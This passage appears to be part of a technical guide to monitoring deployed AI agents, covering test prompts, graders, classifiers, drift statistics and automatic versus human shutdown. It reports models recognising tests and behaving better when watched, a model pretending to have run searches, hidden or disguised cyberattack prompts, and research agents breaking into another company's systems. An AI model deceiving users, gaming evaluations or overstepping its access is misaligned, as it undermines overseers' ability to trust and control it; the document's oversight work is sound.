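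They also measure the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share. Refusals fell by 7 percentage points and payments rose by 7, so the distance is 0.07. The distance would also be 0.07 if the agent had moved 7 per cent of its answers from paying to refusing, which would be an improvement. The distance therefore measures behavioural drift, a change in how the model tends to behave, and the statements are still needed to determine whether the change is acceptable.

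PRISM reruns its tests on each agent every day. An AI model writes the tests from a plain description of the agent's job, and staff then edit them. Each test contains a customer's side of a conversation, the criteria for passing, and made-up replies from the agent's tools, so that no real order changes. Chaitanya and Gundakaram tried PRISM for 21 days on 35 agents from Yellow.ai, the company they work for. Each agent had between 12 and 147 tests. Of the 735 daily runs, 728 found no failures. The other seven found failures in four agents, and PRISM produced repaired instructions in each case within 24 hours.

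The trial is better evidence that daily testing is affordable than that it catches most faults, although Chaitanya and Gundakaram present the result as 99 per cent reliability. Nobody counted separately how many faults occurred, so the trial can't show how many the tests missed. It also had no comparison for ordinary variation between runs, so some of the seven failures may have been due to chance. GPT-4.1 served as both agent and grader, so a change to the model could alter both at once. That is a good reason to use a different model as the grader and keep its version fixed.

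A daily run can also leave a fault in place for almost a day. For the shop, that could mean 500 refund requests.

#### Grading real conversations

Live conversations include situations that no test writer imagined. The share of them that the shop has to grade depends on its traffic. Suppose a fault affects 0.8 per cent of conversations, as Anthropic's routing error did at first. A service with a million conversations a day could grade 1 per cent of them and expect about 80 bad ones in the sample. The shop, with 500 a day, should grade them all, because if it graded only 5 per cent it would wait five days on average for a single bad one.

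A developer can also use real conversations to test a model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes recent ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details removed, cuts each off after one of the user's messages, and lets the new model write the next reply. Graders then label the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, so the team can check the forecast it made from the simulated replies. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

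Among the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12. Predictions based on OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7. The method's forecasts of the rate were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate. Over all 20 categories, however, it did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, mainly because many rates hardly changed.

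The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the live service, some of which they have since corrected. Even so, a new version that passes a replay test needs watching once it has users.

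Rare faults are even harder to catch. A sample of a million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of including a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The sample also leaves out business customers, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A shop that reaches its model through an API can't assume that the developer's check covers its customers, so it has to grade its own conversations.

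A new deployer has no conversations to replay, but it could start with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production data, so old public conversations are a usable substitute until the deployer has its own.

#### Classifiers on every request and reply

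A sample can miss the one conversation that mattered, so some developers run a classifier on every conversation. Using a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. Google DeepMind tested a much cheaper kind of classifier for Gemini, called a probe (unrelated to the probes in Kubernetes), which reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The probe takes each token's activations from a layer in the middle of the model and turns them into a score. Gemini has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model for a verdict.

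A long prompt makes this harder. If someone hides a short request for help with a cyberattack among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code, the harmless tokens outweigh the request when the scores are averaged. The simplest classifier missed 99 per cent of such attacks. The version the researchers selected averages the scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, and it missed 3 per cent. The table compares this version with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers instructed to label the same requests.

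| Type of request | Error | Activation classifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks hidden in long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model has disguised as a story | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

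An activation classifier and a language model can work together. The system uses the classifier's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends the uncertain cases to the language model. With about 8 per cent of requests going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since added classifiers of this general kind to public versions of Gemini.

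Kramár and colleagues studied only what users send, which is the main limitation of their work for a behavioural health check. Flagged requests may rise because more people are attempting cyberattacks, while the model behaves exactly as before. Rolling back the model for that reason would be wrong. A check on the model also needs a classifier for its replies or actions, which the researchers name as future work. The operator can then measure how often the model complies with harmful requests, and a rise in that rate is evidence about the model itself.

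#### Action logs and user reports

An agent's action log shows what the agent tried to do as well as what it did. If the agent asks for a £400 refund and the tool refuses, the limit has worked, but the refusal is still worth recording. One refusal might be a slip, but twenty in an hour, starting just after somebody changed the instructions, would suggest that the change was at fault. Attempts to open files or contact addresses unrelated to the task are similar early signs of a problem. Ordinary code can count these attempts and the refusals without using a model to judge them.

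A log can't show that a permitted action was a mistake. For example, an agent can stay within its limits while refunding £30 for a lamp the customer never returned. A grader could catch this by comparing the conversation with the shop's stock records, and warehouse staff could catch it by noticing that the lamp never arrived.

User reports are slow but can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. In 2025, users' descriptions of specific changes in behaviour helped Anthropic isolate its bugs, but for weeks the company had no clear way to connect the complaints to changes it had recently made. A report button that automatically attaches the time, the server and the versions of the model and instructions would help. If most complaints came from one group of servers, staff would know where to look before reading any conversations.

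### When the model recognises a test

The most serious objection to test prompts is that a model may recognise them and behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 recognised tests easily when Williams and colleagues gave it complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the tests recognisable. A health check that sends the words "test from litellm" would presumably be even easier to recognise.

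Those figures measure what the model could tell when asked. A model doing its work may not consider whether it is being evaluated, or may not act on the answer. The same study therefore looked at the model's written reasoning. In tests for scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own aims), GPT-5.2 wrote in 26.8 per cent of cases that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018 per cent in real conversations.

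There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results, and cite Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 as examples. An operator who relied only on such tests could keep a misbehaving model running because it did well on them.

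Test prompts remain useful for detecting accidental faults, such as a compiler bug or a wrong refund policy, because a model can't avoid these faults by recognising a test. They are weak evidence about deception, or about any rule that the model has a reason to follow only when somebody is watching.

For these, the check can use real traffic. A grader reads customers' conversations after they have happened, so there is no test for the model to notice. Replayed conversations come close, since GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of them as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Agents are harder to replay because their tasks need files and tools that respond believably. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools in replays of OpenAI employees' coding work. At first, a judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time. This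 rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, when the imitator could also consult the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services.

The shop still needs tests alongside real traffic, because it can't wait for a customer to ask for somebody else's address to find out what the agent would do. To build a test, it can take a real conversation and change only the final message, which keeps most of the ordinary detail that makes a conversation look genuine. It should also compare test results with grades from live conversations. If the agent looks up the order in every test but in only nine out of ten real conversations, the tests are misleading and the shop should trust the live figure.

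### From three probes to three behavioural checks

The startup, readiness and liveness probes ask questions that have close equivalents for behaviour, but the actions have to change.

A behavioural startup gate tests a new version before it receives any traffic. It should run after every change to the instructions, tools or routing, as well as to the weights, because most of the faults described above did not involve changes to the weights. After the 2026 problems, Anthropic decided that each change to Claude Code's standing instructions must pass a broad set of tests for each model. The Decoder reports that, for changes that might affect the model's intelligence, Anthropic also plans gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a new version runs for a while before wider release. A failure at the gate does little harm because customers stay on the current version.

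A behavioural readiness check diverts traffic from servers that are giving bad answers. This suits a fault that affects only some servers, like Anthropic's routing error. Existing conversations have to be moved as well as new ones, because otherwise current users would stay on the faulty servers. If every server fails the check, no healthy server is left to take the traffic.

A version check replaces the liveness probe. It tests whether this version of the whole system should still be in service. A failed check triggers a rollback, or withdrawal if no earlier version is acceptable, because a restart would bring back the same weights and instructions. The gate can't replace this check, because behaviour may change after release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between successive models, though OpenAI also changed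 the instructions during that time.

A deployer that rents its model can't remove one of the developer's servers from use, but it can choose between routes to the model, such as two cloud providers. A gateway like LiteLLM treats each route as a separate deployment. LiteLLM's background checks run every 300 seconds by default, but the deployer would have to add a grader to judge behaviour. It must also request the health of a specific model by name, because according to LiteLLM's manual, a general request for all models returns a success code even if every deployment is unhealthy. A request about one named model returns an error when none of its deployments works.

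### A specification for the refund agent

The shop could write its checks as follows. The format is invented and Kubernetes does not support it, so the shop would need a small separate program to read the checks and carry out the actions. The numbers are examples, not recommended limits.

```yaml
record_versions: [model, instructions, tools, grader]  # with every verdict

startup_gate:
  run_after: any change to model, instructions, tools or routing
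  scripted_tests: 60 conversations, 5 runs each  # imitation payment tool
  replayed_traffic: 1000 recent conversations
  pass_if: no severe breach, and every ordinary statement within its limit
  after_pass: 20% of customers for 24 hours, then everyone
  on_failure: keep the current version

readiness_check:
  run: every 30 minutes on each of 2 deployments
  tests: 5 prompts through the agent's own program
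  failures_in_a_row: 2
  on_failure: move all conversations to the other deployment
  if_both_fail: roll back and end open sessions
  return_after: 3 passes in a row

version_check:                          # replaces liveness
  severe:
    source: payment records and network log
    failures: 1
    on_wrong_payment: disable the refund tool
    on_data_leak: cut network and model link, cancel credentials
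  ordinary:
    source: grader on every conversation
    failures_in_a_row: 2 batches of 50 conversations
    on_failure: roll back and end open sessions
  if_earlier_version_fails: withdraw the agent, open the web form
  restart: never
  return: by hand
```

The first line includes the grader because the grader can change too. If its version changes on the same day as a failure, staff should suspect the grader as well as the agent.

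At the gate, the scripted tests cover rare and severe situations, and the replayed conversations cover ordinary ones. Serving a fifth of the customers for a day gives the shop about 100 more conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in 20 will almost certainly appear among them, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing, so the version check has to stay on afterwards.

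The readiness check is slow compared with a Kubernetes probe because running it more often would require too many test conversations. Five prompts every half-hour on two deployments come to 480 test conversations a day, nearly as many as the shop has with real customers. Running the check every five minutes would raise that to 2,880. Because the check must fail twice in a row, the shop detects a complete breakdown in behaviour within 30 to 60 minutes. An intermittent fault may take much longer to detect or be missed, because each check uses only five prompts.

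This delay would be intolerable for a data leak, so the version check looks for severe breaches directly in the logs, without waiting for the test prompts. A single breach triggers the narrow stop that fits the fault. The refund tool should also refuse payments above £100. If one appears in the payment company's records anyway, both the agent and the tool's limit have failed, and the shop should stop issuing refunds until it knows why.

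Ordinary breaches allow more time. The shop takes about two and a half hours to handle fifty conversations, so two bad batches in a row trigger a rollback roughly five to seven hours after a clear fault begins. Smaller batches would trigger it sooner but cause more false trips, because a few odd conversations make up a larger share of a small batch.

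## Setting the threshold: false alarms and missed faults

The refund agent's specification uses batches of 50 conversations, five test prompts and two failures in a row. These numbers determine how often the shop stops a healthy agent and how long a faulty one keeps running. To choose them well, the shop first has to know how much its check results vary when nothing has changed.

### The smallest change a check can detect

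Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this variation for a set of test questions. Thirty questions ask whether a model would turn down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need, and another 30 ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified by its operator. Each question has six paraphrases, giving 180 prompts per subject. A further 35 prompts are plainly harmful requests. A separate model labels every answer as aligned or not.

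Kaplan tested two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B does not. To create faults of known size, he fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions and answers, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each result with a version trained only on the correct answers, to separate the effect of the bad advice from that of fine-tuning.

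In the first test, a null test, each version of a model answered every prompt twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On the self-interest questions, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points. If a shop's pass rate falls from 95 to 92 per cent between Monday and Tuesday, the drop may therefore be due to chance.

Kaplan then calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time while raising a false alarm for 5 per cent of unchanged models. This drift is 2.8 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a comparison. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, which was the best case because the model gave the aligned answer about 95 per cent of the time and its answers varied little. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off.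 On the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the detectable drift takes four times as many questions. If the shop cut 30 such questions to 5, the detectable drift would rise from 3 points to more than 7 in the best case, and from 11 to about 27 in the worst. The five prompts in the shop's readiness check can therefore show that the agent has broken down, but not that it has become slightly worse.

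Extra paraphrases help less than new questions, because a model that gets one wording wrong tends to get the others wrong too. In the worst comparison, this correlation tripled the variance, so 180 answers gave about as much information as 60 independent ones. A better grader would also have helped little, because the grader accounted for 2 to 16 per cent of the variability. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness.

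A preliminary run supports setting a separate threshold for each kind of behaviour. After harmful training, Qwen's score for self-interest fell by about 18 points, but its overall score across the seven kinds that Kaplan tested fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan asked the same fine-tuned versions of Qwen the same questions with reasoning on and with it off, a setting that operators often change.

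| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, on | Harmful medical answers, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

At a harmful share of 75 per cent, a test with reasoning on would have passed a model that drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. In a separate experiment on the same version, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, even though the limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. The model did not appear to be hiding bad intentions, because its written reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. Kaplan suggests two explanations, but the experiments don't show which is right. Training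 on answers without reasoning may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, or reasoning may have let its original safety training take effect again.

A health check therefore has to cover every reasoning setting that customers can reach, including any shorter one the operator uses to save money or cope with heavy traffic. For example, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, earlier results at the higher setting would not have been enough to show that the new default was safe.

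The figures may not carry over to other systems. Both models are small, and Kaplan produced the drift by deliberately fine-tuning them on medical and financial advice. He did not test developers' own updates or agents that use tools. Two AI judges rated his prompts an average of 6 out of 7 for looking like tests, so the study can't rule out a model that hides drift on purpose. The unmodified model's scores also varied by up to about 3 points when it ran on different servers, so a check that compares one server with another could mistake that variation for drift. The method is easier to transfer, since the shop can run its whole check twice on the approved version of its agent and treat the difference as noise.

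### How often the check would stop a healthy agent

A check that runs every 10 minutes runs 52,560 times a year. If it wrongly fails a healthy agent 1 per cent of the time, and one failure is enough to stop the agent, the shop will have about 526 false trips a year. Requiring three failures in a row reduces this to about one every 19 years, provided each failure is independent of the last.

The drawback is delay, and its length depends heavily on how reliably a single check detects the fault. The table shows the average time from the start of a fault to the stop.

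| Failures needed | False trips a year | Delay if a check detects the fault 90% of the time | Delay at 50% | Delay at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 526 | 6 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Two in a row | 5 | 18 minutes | 55 minutes | 18 hours |
| Three in a row | 0.05 | 32 minutes | 2.2 hours | 7.7 days |

Requiring three failed checks in a row works well for a fault that shows up in almost every check. It works poorly for an intermittent fault, like the compiler bug that Anthropic had in 2025, because each check that passes by chance resets the count.

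The operator partly controls the false-failure rate of a single check by choosing the pass mark. Suppose the grader finds an ordinary breach in 2 per cent of the refund agent's conversations when the agent is healthy, and in 10 per cent when its instructions are faulty. The shop handles about 3,650 batches of 50 conversations a year and rolls back after two bad batches in a row. It still has to decide how many breaches make a batch bad.

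| Breaches that make a batch bad | Healthy batches that fail | Faulty batches that fail | False trips a year | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.8% | 89% | 21 | 6 hours |
| 4 | 1.8% | 75% | 1.1 | 7½ hours |
| 5 | 0.3% | 57% | 0.04 | 12 hours |

A threshold of four looks like the best choice. Moving from three to four removes about 20 false trips a year and adds an hour and a half of delay, whereas moving from four to five removes one more and adds over four hours. The shop would need its own breach rates to set the threshold properly. It also has to add up the false trips from all its checks, because five checks that each cause one a year will together stop the agent about every ten weeks.

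### Failures that share a cause

The figure of 0.05 false trips a year comes from multiplying three 1 per cent chances together, which is valid only if one false failure doesn't make the next more likely. Repeating the same test prompts breaks this assumption. If a prompt mentions a delivery charge that the shop changed this morning, the agent will give the new charge, and the check will fail it at 10:00, 10:10 and 10:20. Sharing a grader between checks also breaks it, because a grader that wrongly marks a new polite phrase as a promise of a refund will do so every time.

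Even a few such cases undo most of the benefit of repetition. If a tenth of the 526 false failures came in runs of three with a common cause, that would cause about 18 false trips a year, one per run, compared with one in 19 years under the simple calculation. A customer of a closed model can't fully rule out such runs because, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out, it has no way to verify that repeated calls are statistically independent.

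The shop can draw its prompts at random from a large pool, so that one outdated prompt doesn't make every check fail. It can also run the check for four weeks without letting it stop the model. Over those weeks it would expect about 40 false failures and less than one pair of consecutive failures. If it finds five pairs, the failures share causes, and the shop should look for them before it relies on the rule.

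### Voting among several graders

The shop could avoid the delay of repeated checks by having three graders judge the same answers at once. The table assumes that each grader wrongly fails a healthy agent 1 per cent of the time, misses a fault 10 per cent of the time, and makes its errors independently. The agent stops as soon as the vote goes against it.

| Rule | Healthy agent fails | False trips a year | Fault missed |
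|---|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 1% | 526 | 10% |
| One of three | 3% | 1,561 | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 16 | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 0.05 | 27.1% |

On these assumptions, requiring two of three graders to report a fault gives fewer false alarms and fewer missed faults than using a single grader. Requiring only one of three suits faults that the shop must catch, if the response is mild, such as passing a conversation to staff. Requiring all three almost never stops a healthy agent but misses more than a quarter of faults.

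Real graders share many of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of the same pairs. The three models come from different companies, and each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

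By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The correlation here was 0.56, so three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Independent judges of this quality would reach about 98 per cent accuracy by majority vote, but the actual majority reached 93.3 per cent. On a second set of questions, about safety, the majority was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the average judge.

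Those judges compared pairs of answers, so the correlation may differ for a pass-or-fail check. But if it were as high, the two-of-three rule would cause at least 300 false trips a year, not 16.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and found that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent voters would almost never have been wrong. The task was hard, because two-thirds of the sentences were chosen for moderate or high disagreement among their human labellers. Even so, a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes.

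Mixing strong and weak graders makes their errors less alike. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. But a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the three leading models on their own. A different kind of evidence would make a better second vote. The payment company's records don't depend on how a grader interprets a polite phrase, so when a grader reports a wrong refund and the records also show one, that is strong evidence that the refund was wrong.

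### What an alarm means

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common faults are as well as on how good the check is. Suppose a fault is present during 1 in 10,000 checks, and a check raises an alarm 90 per cent of the time when there is a fault and 1 per cent of the time when the agent is healthy. In a million checks, 100 take place during a fault, and 90 of those raise an alarm. The other 999,900 take place when the agent is healthy, and 9,999 of those raise an alarm too. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9 per cent, are real.

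Bayes' rule gives the same result and is easier to extend to repeated checks. The odds of a fault before the check are 1 to 9,999. A failed check is 90 times as likely with a fault as without one (90 per cent divided by 1 per cent), so each failed check multiplies the odds by 90. After two independent failed checks, the probability of a fault is about 45 per cent. After three, it is about 99 per cent.

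If a shared cause makes a tenth of the false failures come in runs of three, as in the earlier example, three failures in a row indicate a real fault only about 18 per cent of the time.

The starting odds also change over time. Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026 mostly followed changes made by its own engineers. If a fault is present in 1 in 100 checks on the day after a change, the probability of a fault is about 48 per cent after one failure and about 99 per cent after two. The shop could act on two failures just after a release and wait for three in weeks without a release. How high the probability should be before a stop depends on how much harm a false trip would do compared with letting a fault continue.

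### Tests that accumulate evidence

Counting failures in a row throws information away. Four failures in five checks are strong evidence of a fault, but the agent keeps running if the third check passes. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result is worse, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried this on simulated streams of grades in which nothing had changed. The test was set to the usual 5 per cent level but raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of the streams.

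A sequential test allows for being checked after every observation. One kind uses e-values, numbers that average no more than 1 while the agent is healthy. Since their average is limited, they can rarely be large, and *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that independent e-values can be multiplied together as data arrive and remain valid. For the refund agent, the shop could keep a running score W that starts at 1 and changes after each conversation:

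W(new) = W(old) × (1 + λ(x − p))

Here x is 1 if the conversation contains a breach and 0 if it doesn't, p is the highest acceptable breach rate, and λ sets how much each conversation changes the score. With p at 2 per cent and λ at 4, a breach multiplies the score by 4.92 and a clean conversation multiplies it by 0.92. If the agent breaches its rules in 2 per cent of conversations, the multiplier averages 1, so the expected score stays the same.

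A shop that stops the agent when the score W reaches 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever stopping a healthy one. A healthy agent's score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game, and whose chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. Five breaches in 40 conversations bring the score to about 156 and stop the agent, while four bring it to only about 29. If the breach rate rises to 10 per cent just as the shop starts counting, the score reaches 100 after about 60 conversations, or three hours.

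In this version, a long healthy period drives the score close to zero, so a later fault takes a long time to raise it. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, fixes this by never letting the score fall below its starting value. Its guarantee is weaker, because a score that keeps restarting will eventually cause a false trip. With CUSUM, a threshold of 182,500, the number of conversations in a year, keeps false trips at least a year apart on average. A rise to a 10 per cent breach rate would then trigger a stop after about seven hours, much like the batch rule with a limit of four. The bound on false trips is cautious, so a shop that simulated its own healthy traffic could probably set a lower threshold and react sooner.

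#### When the grader has changed

None of these tests can distinguish a worse agent from a stricter grader. To separate the two, Li mixes a set of old items that people have already graded into the grader's work. The agent can't affect these items, so if their grades move, the grader has changed. With 200 items and one inserted at every fifth position, this method detected a real change of grader version in all 60 runs. It raised no false alarms about the agent, but this was partly because the new grader was more lenient and the main test looked only for falling scores.

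A harder test used stricter grading instructions. Li's method attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs, after allowing extra time for the human-graded items to catch up. In a test with an artificial change, 50 items inserted at every twentieth position were too few, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the grader had changed.

The detection took a few hundred items, or most of the shop's conversations for a day. It would be quicker to have the grader regrade all 200 old conversations as soon as an alarm sounds. If the grades are the same as before, the shop can be more confident that the agent is at fault.

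### Rare and grave events

Every method so far relies on counting, which fails when the harm is rare. If an event happens once in 10,000 conversations, the shop needs about 30,000 conversations, or 60 days of them, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one example. Measuring a rate takes far more conversations. According to *SCARCE* (2026), estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10 per cent by plain sampling takes about 10 million samples.

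Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a million requests a day and a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer will produce one a day on average. They also put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 per cent of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness. Some of the rise may be false alarms, because another model labelled the answers, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to flag many questions by mistake. Even so, a single run of a test prompt is poor evidence that a model will always refuse.

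Developers can estimate such risks with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for how much less likely the original was to write each one. This takes a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a shop renting its model doesn't have. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from the riskiest prompts in a small test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but an error of up to ten times is too large for setting a limit that triggers a stop.

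For grave harms, one confirmed event should therefore be enough to trigger a stop, as it is in the shop's version check. Abbas and colleagues likewise place a hard limit on severe harms. Suppose the shop will tolerate a leak of customer records in no more than one conversation in a million. An agent just within that limit would have about a 1 per cent chance of any leak in its first 10,000 conversations. A single leak in that period is already good evidence that the agent exceeds the limit, and waiting for a second would expose another customer.

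The shop does have to confirm the event, because a grader's report of a rare event is usually wrong. If a grader flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations and real leaks occur in 1 in 10,000, about 99 of every 100 flags will be false. The version check avoids this problem for leaks by reading the network log, but dangerous advice leaves no such record. When a grader flags dangerous advice, the shop can hold that one conversation while a person or a different kind of check reviews the reply, and stop the agent if the report is right.

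## Human trigger, automatic trigger, or both

Holding one conversation until a person has reviewed it disrupts the shop very little. Suspending the whole agent takes it away from every customer, while leaving it running during an investigation exposes them all to any fault. The operator should decide in advance whether to suspend the agent or leave it running when an alarm sounds.

### Four arrangements

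| Arrangement | If the fault is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides after an alert | The fault continues until the person acts | Customers notice nothing |
| Software stops the model | The fault ends within seconds or minutes | Customers lose the service until somebody notices and restores it |
| Software suspends the model, then a person confirms the stop or releases the model | The fault ends within seconds or minutes | Customers lose the service until the review ends |
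| Either a person or software may stop the model alone | The fault ends when the first of them acts | Customers lose the service more often, because either can be wrong |

OpenAI adopted a strict version of the first arrangement for its research models after agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new procedure. OpenAI aims for its monitoring software to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

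The rule has no effect if nobody answers the page. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI says it is building a way to end evaluations automatically when paged staff don't respond within a short time.

The company's stated end goal is also a fully autonomous procedure for severe problems. It told two members of Congress on 2 September that it was building automated shutdown, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It has since gone some way towards this with a system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Before a research model produces output, the program running it requests permission from Control Room. A second model monitors the first during training and can send Control Room a signal to refuse. Output ends within 35 seconds of that signal. Since staff can still pause work themselves, this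 is close to the fourth arrangement.

### When to suspend before anyone has looked

An operator can decide whether to suspend a model at once or wait for a reviewer by using three numbers: the probability p that the alarm is genuine, the harm h that a faulty model does each minute, and the loss c from each minute of needless outage. This assumes that stopping a faulty model loses nothing of value, and that the reviewer takes T minutes and then decides correctly.

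If the operator waits, the expected cost is p × h × T, because harm continues for T minutes if the fault is real. If the operator suspends at once, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c × T, because customers lose T minutes of good service if the alarm is false. T appears on both sides and cancels. The operator should therefore suspend at once when

p × h > (1 − p) × c

or, rearranged, when p is greater than c / (h + c).

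Suppose that harm costs £5,000 a minute and a needless outage £1,000 a minute. If the probability of a real fault, p, is 0.2, waiting costs an expected £1,000 a minute and suspending costs £800, so the operator should suspend. At p = 0.1, waiting costs £500 and suspending £900, so the operator should wait. The expected costs are equal when p is one in six, so an alarm can justify a suspension even if it is probably false. With the checks in the previous section, one failure meant a real fault about 1 per cent of the time and two meant 45 per cent, so the operator would suspend after the second.

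A slow reviewer makes both choices more expensive but doesn't change which is better. At p = 0.2, suspending saves an expected £600 if the review takes three minutes and £6,000 if it takes thirty.

A narrower stop lowers c and so justifies acting on weaker evidence. If the refund agent handles 500 requests a day at £40 each and starts paying every customer twice, the shop loses about £14 a minute. Suppose switching off the whole agent costs £10 a minute in extra staff time and lost sales, and switching off only the refund tool costs £2 a minute. The shop should switch off the tool if the probability of a fault is above 12.5 per cent, but the whole agent only if it's above 42 per cent.

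#### When the reviewer's delay matters

The review delay cancels out only because harm accumulates at a constant rate. If the rate of harm instead starts at £1,000 a minute and doubles every ten minutes, as it might when an agent keeps gaining access to new machines, the threshold falls quickly as the review gets longer.

| Time until review ends | Harm if the fault is real | Cost of a needless suspension | Suspend at once if p is above |
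|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | £14,400 | £10,000 | 41% |
| 30 minutes | £101,000 | £30,000 | 23% |
| 60 minutes | £909,000 | £60,000 | 6% |

An operator whose staff answer within ten minutes could sensibly wait for them to respond to an alarm that has a one in five chance of being real. If the same alarm goes off at night, when staff take an hour to answer, the software should suspend the model immediately.

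The case for an automatic stop is even stronger when the harm is irreversible. If an agent may be about to send out customer records, and the leak would cost £1 million however soon somebody noticed it, a half-hour suspension at £1,000 a minute is worthwhile whenever the probability of a leak is above about 3 per cent. Harms that money can't compensate for need a hard limit instead of this calculation.

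Some costs favour review before suspension. Suspending an agent may leave tasks half finished, and cleaning up after them costs the same however long the suspension lasts. If a needless suspension adds £20,000 of such work, the threshold in the first example rises from 17 to 25 per cent for a half-hour review. For a five-minute review it rises to 50 per cent, so an operator with very fast reviewers has good reason to let them look first. But the reviewer may work faster once the model is down and customers are complaining. If a review takes ten minutes during a suspension but thirty while the model runs, the threshold falls from 17 to about 6 per cent.

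### How people perform as triggers

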